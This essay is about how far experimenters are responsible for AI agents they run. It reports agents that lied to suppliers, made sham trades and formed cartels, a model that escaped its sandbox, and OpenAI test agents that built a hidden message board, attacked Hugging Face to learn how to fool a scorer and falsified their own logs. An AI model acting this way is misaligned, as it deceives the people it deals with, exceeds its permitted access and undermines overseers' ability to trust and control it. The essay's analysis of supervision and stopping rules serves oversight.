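| Revenue target | 3 of 3 | $34,514 | $187 |
| Target and audit warning | 0 of 3 | $17,252 | −$2,065 |
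| Target and fraud ban | 0 of 3 | $17,394 | −$3,896 |

Nine runs are not many, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the sentences made no difference and three of the nine runs would have contained sham trades anyway, the chance of all three falling in the first row would be 1 in 84.

The comparison between the plain goal and the target is less controlled, because the plain runs were longer and the rival in them was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which refused every sham trade GPT-6 Astra later offered it, even with the same target. But an agent can propose a sham trade without a willing partner, and no agent did so in the plain runs. The revenue prompt also changed several things at once, so it isn't clear whether the target, the threat or the freedom it gave the agents caused most of the misconduct.

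With either sentence in the prompt, the agents were honest, but they sold real coffee below cost and on average still missed the target. An experimenter who looked only at revenue would have thought the cheating agents were better.

Changing the reward also worked, but only partly. When the target was net income, two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other a kilogram of raw coffee, which had cost about $7, for $12,000. Each booked the sale as profit and kept the overpriced coffee on its books as an asset. The researchers then revalued leftover stock at market prices, so the trades no longer raised net income. The share of runs with sham trades fell from three in three to one in three, but the agents turned to manipulating the market price used for the revaluation.

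### The same goal with different models

Andon Labs has tested dozens of models on simulated vending machines. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the spring 2026 runs, the agent was prompted to do whatever it took to maximise that balance, which gave it a profit goal and hinted that any means were allowed.

In September, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another run, it claimed to be paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in its prompt or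 its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

GPT-6 Astra never lied in this test and made the most money, averaging $15,515 against $9,235 for Opus 5.5. So it was possible to do well at the goal without lying.

Models from the same company also differ. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no deception by that Claude model, though it joined price cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that a newer Claude model told a supplier about a competing quote that didn't exist. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. An experimenter who switches to a new model without changing the prompt may therefore get quite different behaviour.

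Choosing a model with an honest record isn't enough to prevent deception, because that record may not carry over to a different goal. GPT-6 Astra had never lied to a vending supplier, but it proposed the sham coffee trades when its goal had a threat attached.

All these results may not carry over to real people, because the agents may know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because its customers were simulated, and perhaps it would have paid a real customer. But it isn't safe to assume that agents would treat real people better, because Mythos 5 wrongly convinced itself that the real people it was deceiving were simulated.

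### Ordinary competition and pressure

In early work on deception under pressure, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) and Lynch and colleagues (2025) each put a single model into a situation designed to tempt it. Both found that models deceive strategically when the pressure is high enough. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues ran 26 tests built to encourage secret rule-breaking, and OpenAI's o4-mini secretly broke rules 8.7% of the time and o3 13.0%.

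*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents running competing vending machines in a simulation that was not designed to provoke misconduct. It analysed 2,583 emails between the agents, covering 20 simulated years and 13 models. The instructions told the agents to run a profitable business and contained nothing for or against deception. About 12.6% of the emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat, and all 20 runs had some. The rate for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. Ordinary competition led to misconduct about as often as tests built to provoke it, though the two studies counted different things.

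False factual claims made up about 65% of the bad emails, which is roughly one email in twelve overall. Few of them look like planned lies. Among the 131 false-claim emails with reasoning available, the main classifier found none where the agent had clearly decided to deceive, and two other classifiers found four or five. The classifiers could read only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some intent. The agents mostly didn't check their claims. They could have checked each of the 137 false claims about payments against their own bank ledgers, and in 73% of cases the agent had read its ledger within the past simulated day.

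Falling revenue had no detectable effect on whether agents sent bad emails. Agents short of stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending one, and agents that had recently received one from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. For an agent that would otherwise misbehave in 12% of its emails, either figure means a rate of about 18%. These are correlations, and the one for stock shrinks when a different model classifies the emails. Still, they suggest that an agent's behaviour depends on whom it meets as well as on its instructions, and the experimenter decides whom it can meet.

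### Rewarding whatever works

An experimenter can also train or select an agent for results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, and twenty simulated customers chose between them. They then trained each model on its winning pitches. They did the same with election messages and social media posts. In one version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

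Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. With the simpler training, Qwen's rate of misrepresenting products rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. With the training that included comments, Qwen's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

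The paper stresses relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation, which sound worse than they are. Over 1,024 products, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 false pitches to about 15. The increase doesn't show that lying improves sales, because the same training improved Qwen's sales by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Llama's pitches did become more persuasive, and real people preferred them to the originals 56% of the time. The safest reading is that training a model on what an audience likes can make it less truthful without anyone intending it, and that telling it to be truthful doesn't fully prevent this.

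Few hobbyists retrain a model, but they can have a similar effect by choosing the examples it sees. Suppose Ines copies the emails that got the most replies into her agent's notes as examples. If the most successful one falsely claimed twelve local schools as customers, she is teaching the agent to invent customers. She could avoid this by checking the emails for false claims before copying them.

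How much lying pays depends on the chance of being caught. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), simulated sellers can advertise high quality and deliver low. An honest high-quality sale brings $4 of profit, from a price of $8 and a cost of $4. A fraudulent one costs the seller only $2 to supply, so it brings $6 if nobody challenges it. With a warranty, a successful challenge costs the seller another $8 and leaves it $2 down. If p is the chance of a successful challenge, fraud pays more on average when

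6(1 − p) − 2p > 4

that is, when p is below one quarter. In a market that relied on reputation alone, theory predicted that sellers would deceive every time from the first round, and the agents deceived less than that. A reward for lying therefore makes lies more likely without making them inevitable, and a modest chance of detection can remove the reward.

### A scale of contribution

These experiments let us judge how much an experimenter contributed to a lie she didn't plan. The five steps below are ordered from the most direct contribution to the least direct.

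1. *Ordering a lie.* If Ines tells her agent to make up some satisfied customers and it writes "twelve schools", the lie is hers. She didn't choose the number, but nobody would care.
2. *Assigning a false identity.* Suppose the persona file says that the agent is Martha, a retired teacher. A headteacher asks Martha where she taught, and the agent names a school. Ines never planned that answer, but the agent could avoid it only by dropping the persona she gave it. Researchers at the University of Zurich took this step when they had AI accounts pose as invented people on Reddit. Andon Labs did not take it with Mona, which borrowed an employee's name on its own.
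3. *Rewarding results that lying brings.* The revenue target in the coffee simulation is the clearest example. The contribution is larger when honest work can't earn the reward, as with that target and the UK institute's unsolvable tasks, because then the experimenter has left cheating as the only way to succeed.
4. *Omitting an honesty rule.* This matters as much as the rule would have helped. In the coffee simulation it would have helped enormously, and in *Moloch's Bargain* much less. Since a sentence costs nothing to write, there is rarely a good reason to leave it out.
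5. *None of these.* The agent has an achievable goal, an honesty rule and no false identity, and it lies anyway. Ines is still a cause of the lie, because she started the run, but she didn't make it likelier by how she set the agent up.

The order reflects how closely the lie follows from something the experimenter chose, not how much harm it does. A threat and an impossible target could easily produce more lies than a harmless false name.

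The Rathbun experimenter is hard to place among these steps, because the main harm was an attack and no one told the agent to lie. Encouraging a combative temperament is closest to the third step, since it made the attack more likely without asking for it. Stating in the file that everything else was fair game is worse than forgetting a rule, and so are the replies telling the agent not to ask. If the agent wrote the combative lines itself, the experimenter drops to about the fourth step, but is also at fault for not reading the file. In Faisal's account of its fifteen businesses, Andon Labs instead set rules before the agents started. It required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and banned cold outreach.

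Sometimes the contribution can be estimated. Suppose that Ines's agent would put a falsehood in 2% of its emails with a plain goal, and that a threat to replace it raises this to 10%. Of every ten false emails, eight are due to the threat:

(10 − 2) / 10 = 80%

By the same calculation, training accounts for about 36% of Qwen's misrepresented products, and the revenue target accounts for practically all the sham coffee trades. Nobody can tell which eight of the ten emails the threat caused, so the headteacher can't know whether his was one of them. The figure also doesn't measure blame. Ines is more to blame for writing a threat that causes 80% of the lies if she had reason to expect that effect.

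### "I only asked it to promote the site"

Ines would object to being placed on the scale. Thousands of managers tell their staff to win customers every day, and if a salesperson invents a reference, people call the salesperson a fraud, not the manager. The experiments give her some support. Eight models ran a coffee business for profit without misconduct, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first in the vending table without lying. If one model lies and another doesn't when given the same goal, the difference seems to come from the model rather than the goal.

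She is right that setting an ordinary goal doesn't make her responsible for a fraud. Fraud requires choosing to deceive, or at least not caring whether people are deceived. The AI Village's organisers did not invent Heifer's endorsement by asking their agents to reduce global poverty.

But a manager can give such a short instruction because the salesperson already knows that invented references are forbidden and that using one could get them fired. A manager who knew that a new hire put a false claim in one email in twelve would not just say "get me fifty schools" and leave for two weeks. The figure comes from simulated shops and varies a great deal between models, so Ines can't know whether it applies to hers unless she tests it.

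An experimenter has only a weak excuse if the model made the difference, because she chose the model too. In the coffee simulation, sham trades depended on the model, the target and the rival's willingness to join in, and changing any one of them could prevent the fraud. An experimenter who controls the model and the target can't excuse herself by pointing out that neither would have been enough alone.

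A goal also stops being ordinary when people add a tight deadline, a threat or permission to use any means. "Get fifty schools" is a normal request, but "Get fifty schools by Friday or I'll replace you, and I don't care how" is the kind of instruction that gets human staff into trouble. Sugiura and colleagues note that pressure to meet targets is a recurring cause of accounting fraud. When staff cheat to meet an impossible target, people rightly blame the boss who set it, even if the boss never mentioned cheating.

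Ines's original instruction falls somewhere between the two. She set a deadline but made no threat, and she didn't mention honesty. She could have worked out beforehand whether fifty schools in a month was realistic for an unknown website. If honest emails were likely to bring in only ten, she should have asked for ten.

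## What supervision an experimenter owes

Even if Ines gives her agent an honest, achievable goal, she still owes it to the schools to keep some watch on the agent while it runs. Her duty is to take reasonable care over what she has set going. Someone who lights a bonfire doesn't have to watch every spark, but has to stay close enough to notice if the hedge catches fire, and closer on a windy day. What is reasonable depends on how likely and how bad the harm would be, and how hard it is to prevent. Ines might need to read an agent's messages closely if it writes to schools, but hardly check one that sorts her own photographs.

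### Five degrees of supervision

In the strictest form of supervision, a human reads and approves every message before the agent sends it, and can stop false claims as well as accurate messages that nobody would want. This takes the most time, and it catches false claims only if the reviewer can recognise them. An email claiming that Heifer had tested the benefits tool would look fine to someone who hadn't seen Heifer's replies.

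A looser rule requires human approval only before an agent first writes to a new person. The AI Village currently uses this rule, and Binksmith says that agents need no approval to reply to people who wrote to them first. The rule protects strangers from unwanted mail and saves reviewers a lot of reading when conversations are long.

A first-contact rule misses whatever goes wrong later in a conversation, because it doesn't require anyone to look then. Claude Opus 4.6, the Village agent that refused to repay its play-money loan in August 2026, had at first meant to repay it. According to floomf2653's *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, after someone broke into Opus 4.6's account, another agent described the reminders about the loan as a coordinated pressure campaign, and Opus 4.6 then wrote in its notes to ignore all such pressure.

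Sampling, in which the experimenter reads a random selection of the agent's messages, usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If half of the messages contain a falsehood, someone who reads ten has about a 0.1% chance of seeing none. If 2% do, the chance is 82%. The selection also has to cover the whole run, because the first few emails may be accurate, as most of the Village's puzzle-game emails were.

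In automatic screening, software, often a second language model, checks each message and blocks or flags the suspicious ones. Suppose a screen flags 80% of false messages and 5% of the others. If six of Ines's 300 messages are false, it will flag about five of them, along with about fifteen accurate ones, and miss about one. Ines then has to read about twenty messages instead of 300. But a screen for false claims won't stop truthful messages that nobody wants.

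The loosest form of supervision is reading the logs afterwards, which comes too late to protect the first person harmed. The MJ Rathbun experimenter did a version of this by reading the agent's blog. Someone reading logs can find patterns that no single message shows, but logs are long. Tekofsky had reported no stated intention to lie in the Village, but AI Digest later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and did so. That is about one in 1,700, so someone who read a hundred summaries at random would have had about a 6% chance of finding one.

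### The thank-you emails

On 22 December 2025, Binksmith gave the Village's ten agents the holiday goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

The agents mostly sent thank-you emails. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary written by a language model, Claude Opus 4.5 sent eleven on the first day and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent twenty-four. The agents tracked their acts in spreadsheets and checked that each email had reached the Sent folder. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts but had only one confirmed positive reply, from a recipient who runs a chair-caning business. GPT-5.2 told an educational charity that no reply was needed, which made the required confirmation less likely.

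On Christmas Day, Opus 4.5 began emailing famous programmers to thank them. It had worked out how to find the email addresses of GitHub contributors, even when their profiles hide them. At 10:14 a.m. California time, it thanked Anders Hejlsberg, who designed the language C#. At 10:28 it thanked Guido van Rossum, who created Python, and at 10:43 it thanked Rob Pike, who helped create the language Go and UTF-8, the standard text encoding on the web. In the email to Pike, it praised his work for showing that the best solutions often come from removing complexity. It signed with the names of the model and the Village, and a notice at the bottom identified the sender as an AI system.

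Pike posted the email on Bluesky with an obscene reply. He wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry, and he objected to people spending trillions on equipment and then having their "vile machines" thank him for striving for simpler software.

The next day, *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructed the events from the Village's public logs. Willison expected agents to make mistakes. He thought the main problem was letting them email strangers unsolicited without human review, because a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He also criticised the signature, because some readers blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

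Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the organisers hadn't really dealt with the problem. That day they changed the agents' prompt and messaged them, telling them not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith defended giving agents email accounts, because the Village tests them on real-world tasks such as running a shop or organising an event. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but conceded that the organisers should probably have changed the prompt when the agents began writing to organisations about poverty.

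The agents obeyed and began preparing contributions to strangers' software projects instead. Within forty minutes, Binksmith had to ban those too.

### What the autumn emails had shown

The poverty goal began on 20 October and the puzzle-game goal on 3 November, according to AI Digest. Tekofsky's article about the 300 resulting emails appeared on 21 November, a month before the kindness goal began. The organisers therefore knew that their agents would write to strangers in bulk when it seemed useful, without being told to. They had also stepped in during an experiment the agents ran in September, to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

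The article originally said, in a passage Willison quotes, that it was lucky the agents had invented most of the addresses. By December the agents could find real addresses, and nothing else prevented their emails from reaching the public. The new goal also made mass emailing more likely, since ten agents with email accounts were asked to be kind to as many people as possible and get an answer from each.

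The autumn emails gave less warning of how people would react. The problem with those emails was that they made false claims, whereas the email to Pike was polite, honest about its sender and apparently accurate. Someone who had learned only to check for false claims would probably have let it through. In its review of 2025, AI Digest admits that the organisers could have foreseen all of these events, but says that the severity of such failures is hard to predict. By that account, the kind of harm was foreseeable, which is enough to require some precaution but doesn't settle how much.

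### Is ten hours of reading too much?

American courts sometimes answer that question with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who also decided the case of the tugs without radios. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, was holed and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. With someone aboard, the tugs nearby could have saved it. Hand reasoned that a person should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

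B < P × L

Suppose Ines's agent writes 300 emails promoting a benefits tool, as the Village's agents did, and she spends two minutes reading each one, or ten hours in total. All the money figures that follow are assumed. If her time is worth $30 an hour, B is $300.

The first loss to count is the recipients' time. Suppose all 300 emails arrive, nine in ten are unwanted, and each unwanted one takes its recipient a minute, worth 50 cents. The expected loss is 300 × 0.9 × $0.50 = $135. Ines would spend $300 to save other people $135, so by the formula she doesn't owe them a full review. This is to be expected, because checking an email takes at least as long as reading and deleting it.

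Suppose the emails also falsely claim that a charity has endorsed the tool. If this claim has a 10% chance of costing the charity $10,000 in lost donations and staff time, it adds $1,000 to the expected loss.

| Losses counted (all figures assumed) | P × L | B | Does Ines owe a full review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients' time | $135 | $300 | No |
| Recipients' time and harm to the charity | $1,135 | $300 | Yes |

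The second verdict is fairly robust. Even a 2% chance of a $10,000 loss would be enough to justify Ines's ten hours of reading. Her reading won't catch everything, but it only needs to prevent about 26% of the expected loss to be worth the time.

The formula applies to cheaper precautions too. If Ines reads a random twenty of the first hundred emails, finds the false endorsement and holds the other two hundred, she spends forty minutes, or $20, and prevents perhaps two-thirds of the loss. Not having ten hours to read every email therefore doesn't excuse reading none of them.

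The December emails belong in the first row, since nobody reported false endorsements in them. Counting only time, Binksmith can reasonably argue that reading every email would have taken more time than it saved. But the organisers could also have told the agents not to write to strangers, which would have taken minutes. By the formula, they owed that precaution in November, unless it would have prevented a lot of valuable research.

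Willison would have some reason to reject the whole calculation. The formula gives a dollar saved by the experimenter the same weight as a dollar lost by a stranger, although the stranger never agreed to the experiment and gains nothing from it. It also covers only one sender at a time. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) reports a sharp increase in emails that someone has clearly used AI to customise for hundreds of writers and bloggers. If a hundred experimenters each decide that one minute of a person's time is too little to worry about, that person loses an hour and forty minutes.

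Some recipients can't just delete the message. Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to correct an order. Willison thought these emails, and the sketch Mona sent to the police, were much worse than the email to Pike. The suppliers and police had to deal with what they received, so one minute would be far too low an estimate of the time lost.

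### When supervision spoils the result

Supervision can also prevent the experiment from measuring what it is meant to measure. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, quotes Binksmith's defence that it is valuable to observe how agents approach open-ended goals. If a human approves every email, the experiment measures the agent and the human together. The agent also learns from each rejected email what the humans dislike, and may write differently afterwards. If the Village's organisers had held back every email in the autumn, Heifer would never have replied, and nobody would have seen how the agents interpreted Heifer's refusal.

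This is a serious drawback, but much of what the organisers learned in December didn't depend on delivery. The outbox alone would have shown that the agents chose email over other kinds of kindness, searched for hidden addresses and counted sent messages as successes. An experimenter can let the agent press "send" and keep the message on her own server until she has read it. People often take a day to answer email, so the delay needn't look odd to the agent. AI Digest presents the Village's results as proof that certain behaviours can occur rather than as measurements of how often they do, and an undelivered email is equally good proof of what an agent will try to send.

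Delivering messages to real strangers doesn't guarantee that agents will believe the situation is real. AI Digest reports that by late 2025 the agents often assumed they were in training or a test, and that Gemini 3 Pro described the date as a day "in this simulation".

The hold must cover every channel the agent can use to send things out. Willison first thought that the organisers should have disabled the agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could open a free account elsewhere. The agents also moved quickly from email to software contributions, which shows that banning one channel is not enough. An experimenter therefore needs to limit which sites the agent can post to, as well as hold its outbox.

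For findings that depend on replies, she can recruit the recipients. Ines could ask thirty headteachers whether they would accept emails from an AI agent at unannounced times over the next month, and deliver its messages only to those who agree. She wouldn't need to tell the agent. The headteachers might be more patient or more suspicious than people who hadn't been asked, so she would learn less about how the public reacts, but she could still find out whether her agent reports a polite refusal as an endorsement.

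The Village's agents built something similar after the ban. A member of the public suggested a site where people could ask for help, and within hours the agents had a working form with consent boxes and a limit on requests, though the organisers had not approved it by the end of the week. For a later goal, the agents wrote to AI agents outside the Village. AI Digest records that the Village's agents repeatedly reported posting GitHub messages that did not exist, and had to check which of more than thirty attempts at contact were real. So false reports like these can come to light even when the intended recipients are software, but outside agents also have owners whose time matters.

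Neither design works if the question is how unwarned strangers respond to an agent. In that case the experimenter is also studying the strangers, and she needs the same kind of justification as for any research on people without their consent.

### Checking the people who check

In January 2026 Singapore launched a framework for AI agents. IMDA, the government agency that published it, advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, rather than for everything. Sending an email is irreversible, so a literal reading would require approval for all 300 of Ines's. A more workable rule would require it for the first message to each school, any claim about a named organisation, and any payment. After the café case, Willison asked more broadly that experimenters keep a human in the loop for all outbound actions that affect other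 people.

IMDA also wants organisations to audit their human oversight regularly, because of automation bias. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* defines this as the tendency to trust an automated system too much because it has been reliable. After two hundred harmless emails, Ines may approve the next hundred without properly reading them. She could test herself by having a friend slip a few false messages into the queue, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans to see whether staff notice.

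Ines should also read the replies to her agent's emails. Van Rossum answered Opus 4.5's thanks with "Stop", and another programmer, Dan Abramov, wrote that spamming people was not a kindness and asked the agent to raise the matter with the whole Village. Both complaints went to the agent's inbox. The agents seem to have discussed them only after the ban, since one wrote that the complaints validated Adam Binksmith's "new policy". Binksmith says that Pike's reaction and the public criticism led to the ban. He also says that today's agents often don't read incoming email, so a headteacher who asks Ines's agent to leave him alone may get no response unless Ines checks its inbox or puts her own address in every message.

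## When an experiment must be paused or stopped

Suppose a complaint does reach Ines from a headteacher who has found out that the twelve schools don't exist. She has to decide whether to keep the agent running, and she will decide better if she worked out most of the answer before the run began.

A stopping rule is a condition, set before a run, for ending the experiment, such as "If the agent poses as a real person, I switch it off." An intervention threshold is a condition for a human to step in while the experiment continues. For example, an experimenter might hold all outgoing mail after any complaint until she has read the exchange. An experimenter who has set neither can still stop the run, but she has to rely on her judgement at the time.

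OpenAI used both judgement and an intervention threshold with a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how staff trying out the model told it to post some results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. After incidents like this, which its tests had not anticipated, OpenAI used its judgement and paused access to the model. It later restored access with an intervention threshold, under which a monitor pauses a session when the model seems to be getting round a restriction, and the user then decides whether to continue.

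Experimenters will always need judgement, because they can't write rules for behaviour that nobody has imagined. Experimenters who rely on judgement can act quickly, as when the UK AI Security Institute ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. But the MJ Rathbun experimenter also relied on judgement, and left the agent running for six days after it had attacked someone.

### How clinical trials stop

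Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A large drug trial usually has a monitoring board of doctors and statisticians who have no stake in the result. At set intervals, the board reviews how each group of patients is doing, while the doctors treating them typically don't know who is getting the drug. Before the trial starts, the board and the researchers agree on how strong the evidence of harm must be before the board recommends stopping. Boards also recommend stopping when a drug works so well that withholding it would be wrong, or when a trial can no longer answer its question (futility).

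One reason to fix the rules beforehand is that repeated testing makes false positives more likely. If researchers test a useless drug five times during a trial at the usual 5% error level, the chance that at least one test shows a spurious effect is about 14%. Boards therefore demand stronger evidence at each test than they would from a single test at the end. The other reason is that people are tempted to change a threshold once they see whether their results have crossed it.

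The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that calm irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors already prescribed such drugs widely because they reasonably assumed that fewer irregular beats meant fewer deaths. In April 1989 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the three drugs. In the final count, 63 of about 750 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of about 750 on placebo. A doctor who was sure that the drugs worked could easily have put the early deaths down to chance.

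Curiosity can distort an experimenter's judgement as badly as confidence can. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a two-week mock prison at Stanford University, with students as guards and prisoners and himself as superintendent. The guards soon began humiliating the prisoners, but Zimbardo stopped the study only on the sixth day, after Christina Maslach, a psychologist who was not running it, saw what was happening and objected. He later acknowledged that he had become absorbed in his role.

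An experimenter watching an agent is in a similar position. The stranger its behaviour becomes, the more she wants to see what it does next, although strange behaviour is often the reason to stop. Ines can't convene a monitoring board for a coach trip website, but she can let Tomas read the log and give him a way to switch the agent off. He isn't fully independent because he is her friend, but he has less at stake than she does because the website isn't his.

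### Counting false messages

A rule such as "stop if the agent says false things too often" needs a numerical threshold. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a suitable test during the Second World War, when armies had to inspect large batches of supplies. It lets the inspector stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject a batch, instead of checking a fixed number of items.

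Suppose Ines can tolerate one false message in 100 but not one in 10. She accepts a 5% chance of halting a tolerable agent and a 5% chance of clearing an intolerable one. She keeps a score that starts at zero and changes with each message she checks.

A false message is ten times as likely to come from the intolerable agent as from the tolerable one, so it adds

ln(0.10 / 0.01) = ln 10 = 2.303

A sound message is slightly less likely to come from the intolerable agent, so it adds

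ln(0.90 / 0.99) = −0.095

She halts the run if the score reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 = 2.944, and clears the agent if it falls to −2.944.

One false message doesn't halt the run, but two within the first 19 do. The score is about 2.98 if the second false message is the 19th message, but about 2.89, just short of the threshold for halting, if it is the 20th. Thirty-one sound messages in a row clear the agent, and a single false one among them delays clearance until the 57th message.

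| Agent's true rate of false messages | Chance of halting by message 19 | Chance of clearing at message 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 73% |
| 2% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 5% | 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 58% | 4% |

In the remaining cases, Ines has to keep checking.

An agent that misleads in 2% of its messages will probably pass, although it would mislead about six schools in a run of 300. "Cleared" means only that a rate of one in 100 fits the results much better than a rate of one in ten. If Ines finds six misled schools unacceptable, she could set the limits at one in 1,000 and one in 100. She would then need 326 sound messages in a row to clear the agent, more than the whole run. No test on 300 messages can give her that assurance, so she would have to read every message before it went out or contact fewer schools.

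Agents can also start well and get worse, as most of the AI Village's did with their puzzle-game emails. Ines can allow for this by never clearing the agent and never letting the score drop below zero, so that good early behaviour can't offset later lies. The run then halts whenever two false messages have no more than 17 sound ones between them. But over 300 messages, an agent with the tolerable 1% rate has a more than one-in-three chance of triggering this rule. The rule therefore works better as an intervention threshold. When it is triggered, Ines pauses the agent, reads the two messages, and lets it continue if the errors were trivial.

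All of this requires somebody who checks the messages and knows enough to recognise a false one. If the checker misses half the falsehoods, an agent with a 10% falsehood rate appears to have a 5% rate, and its chance of passing at message 31 rises from 4% to 20%.

The test also treats all falsehoods alike. An agent that gets a coach's departure time wrong and one that signs an email with a real teacher's name both score 2.303, which is too low to stop either. Some acts should halt a run the first time, including posing as a named person and taking money on false grounds. A single instance can do serious harm, and it is hard to think of a tolerable rate for such acts. If the tolerable rate is zero, the score for one such act is infinite. This rule would have stopped Mona, the café agent, before it emailed officials in a second Andon Labs employee's name.

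### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents more than three weeks before it did. In the summer of 2026, it was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. Staff had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to a hacking test in which the agents were using a shared internal service to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

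OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses an earlier sign. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using such a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. Staff rebuilt it, closed the weakness they had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the repair didn't realise what the message board meant. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board.

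Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data. According to Hugging Face, most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but the agents kept trying.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught it. The company shut the intruder out and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose model was behind it. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On 19 July another alert at OpenAI revealed agents at work in OpenAI's own network, and staff began stopping the tests. They connected the two incidents on 20 July and announced the connection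 the next day. OpenAI had therefore learned of the breach about a week late, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

By then, the agents had been getting onto the internet for 11 days, and the June alert was 22 days old. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents involved, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs, and the rest were finding little of use. The shutdown was incomplete until at least 29 July, when OpenAI found and switched off one more version of the research model.

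### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, the independent evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. Their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had started with tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They already had the answers by cheating, but believed an automated scorer would check how they got them, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the board at the height of the attack still joined in.

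Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days on an impossible task. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those discussed on the board. A futility rule that ended any run after a set amount of effort on a task nobody has solved would have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat. About 7% of the agents had also managed to falsify small parts of their own activity records, as experiments. A stopping rule that depends on the agent's log can fail if the log is false, so the experimenter needs a record that the agent can't alter, such as the mail server's copy of what it sent.

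The investigators did not examine why OpenAI had failed to stop the run, because that was outside the agreed scope. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, criticises the limited access and "very tightly bracketed" scope in Santos Paulo's *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (2026). The criticism is fair with regard to the failure to stop the run, because the public has only OpenAI's account of it, although that account is unflattering.

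### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, sets out when to pause training or testing. Automated monitors now watch training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If a monitor finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

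The most important change is that a run must stop unless the responders can show that nothing is wrong. In June, the run continued because they saw no need to stop it. Half an hour seems short enough, since the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from their first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to control over several groups of machines.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after learning how this incident happened, and a different kind of misbehaviour may be harder to catch. Paging staff would also have achieved little under the old practice, because people received the June alert and let the run continue.

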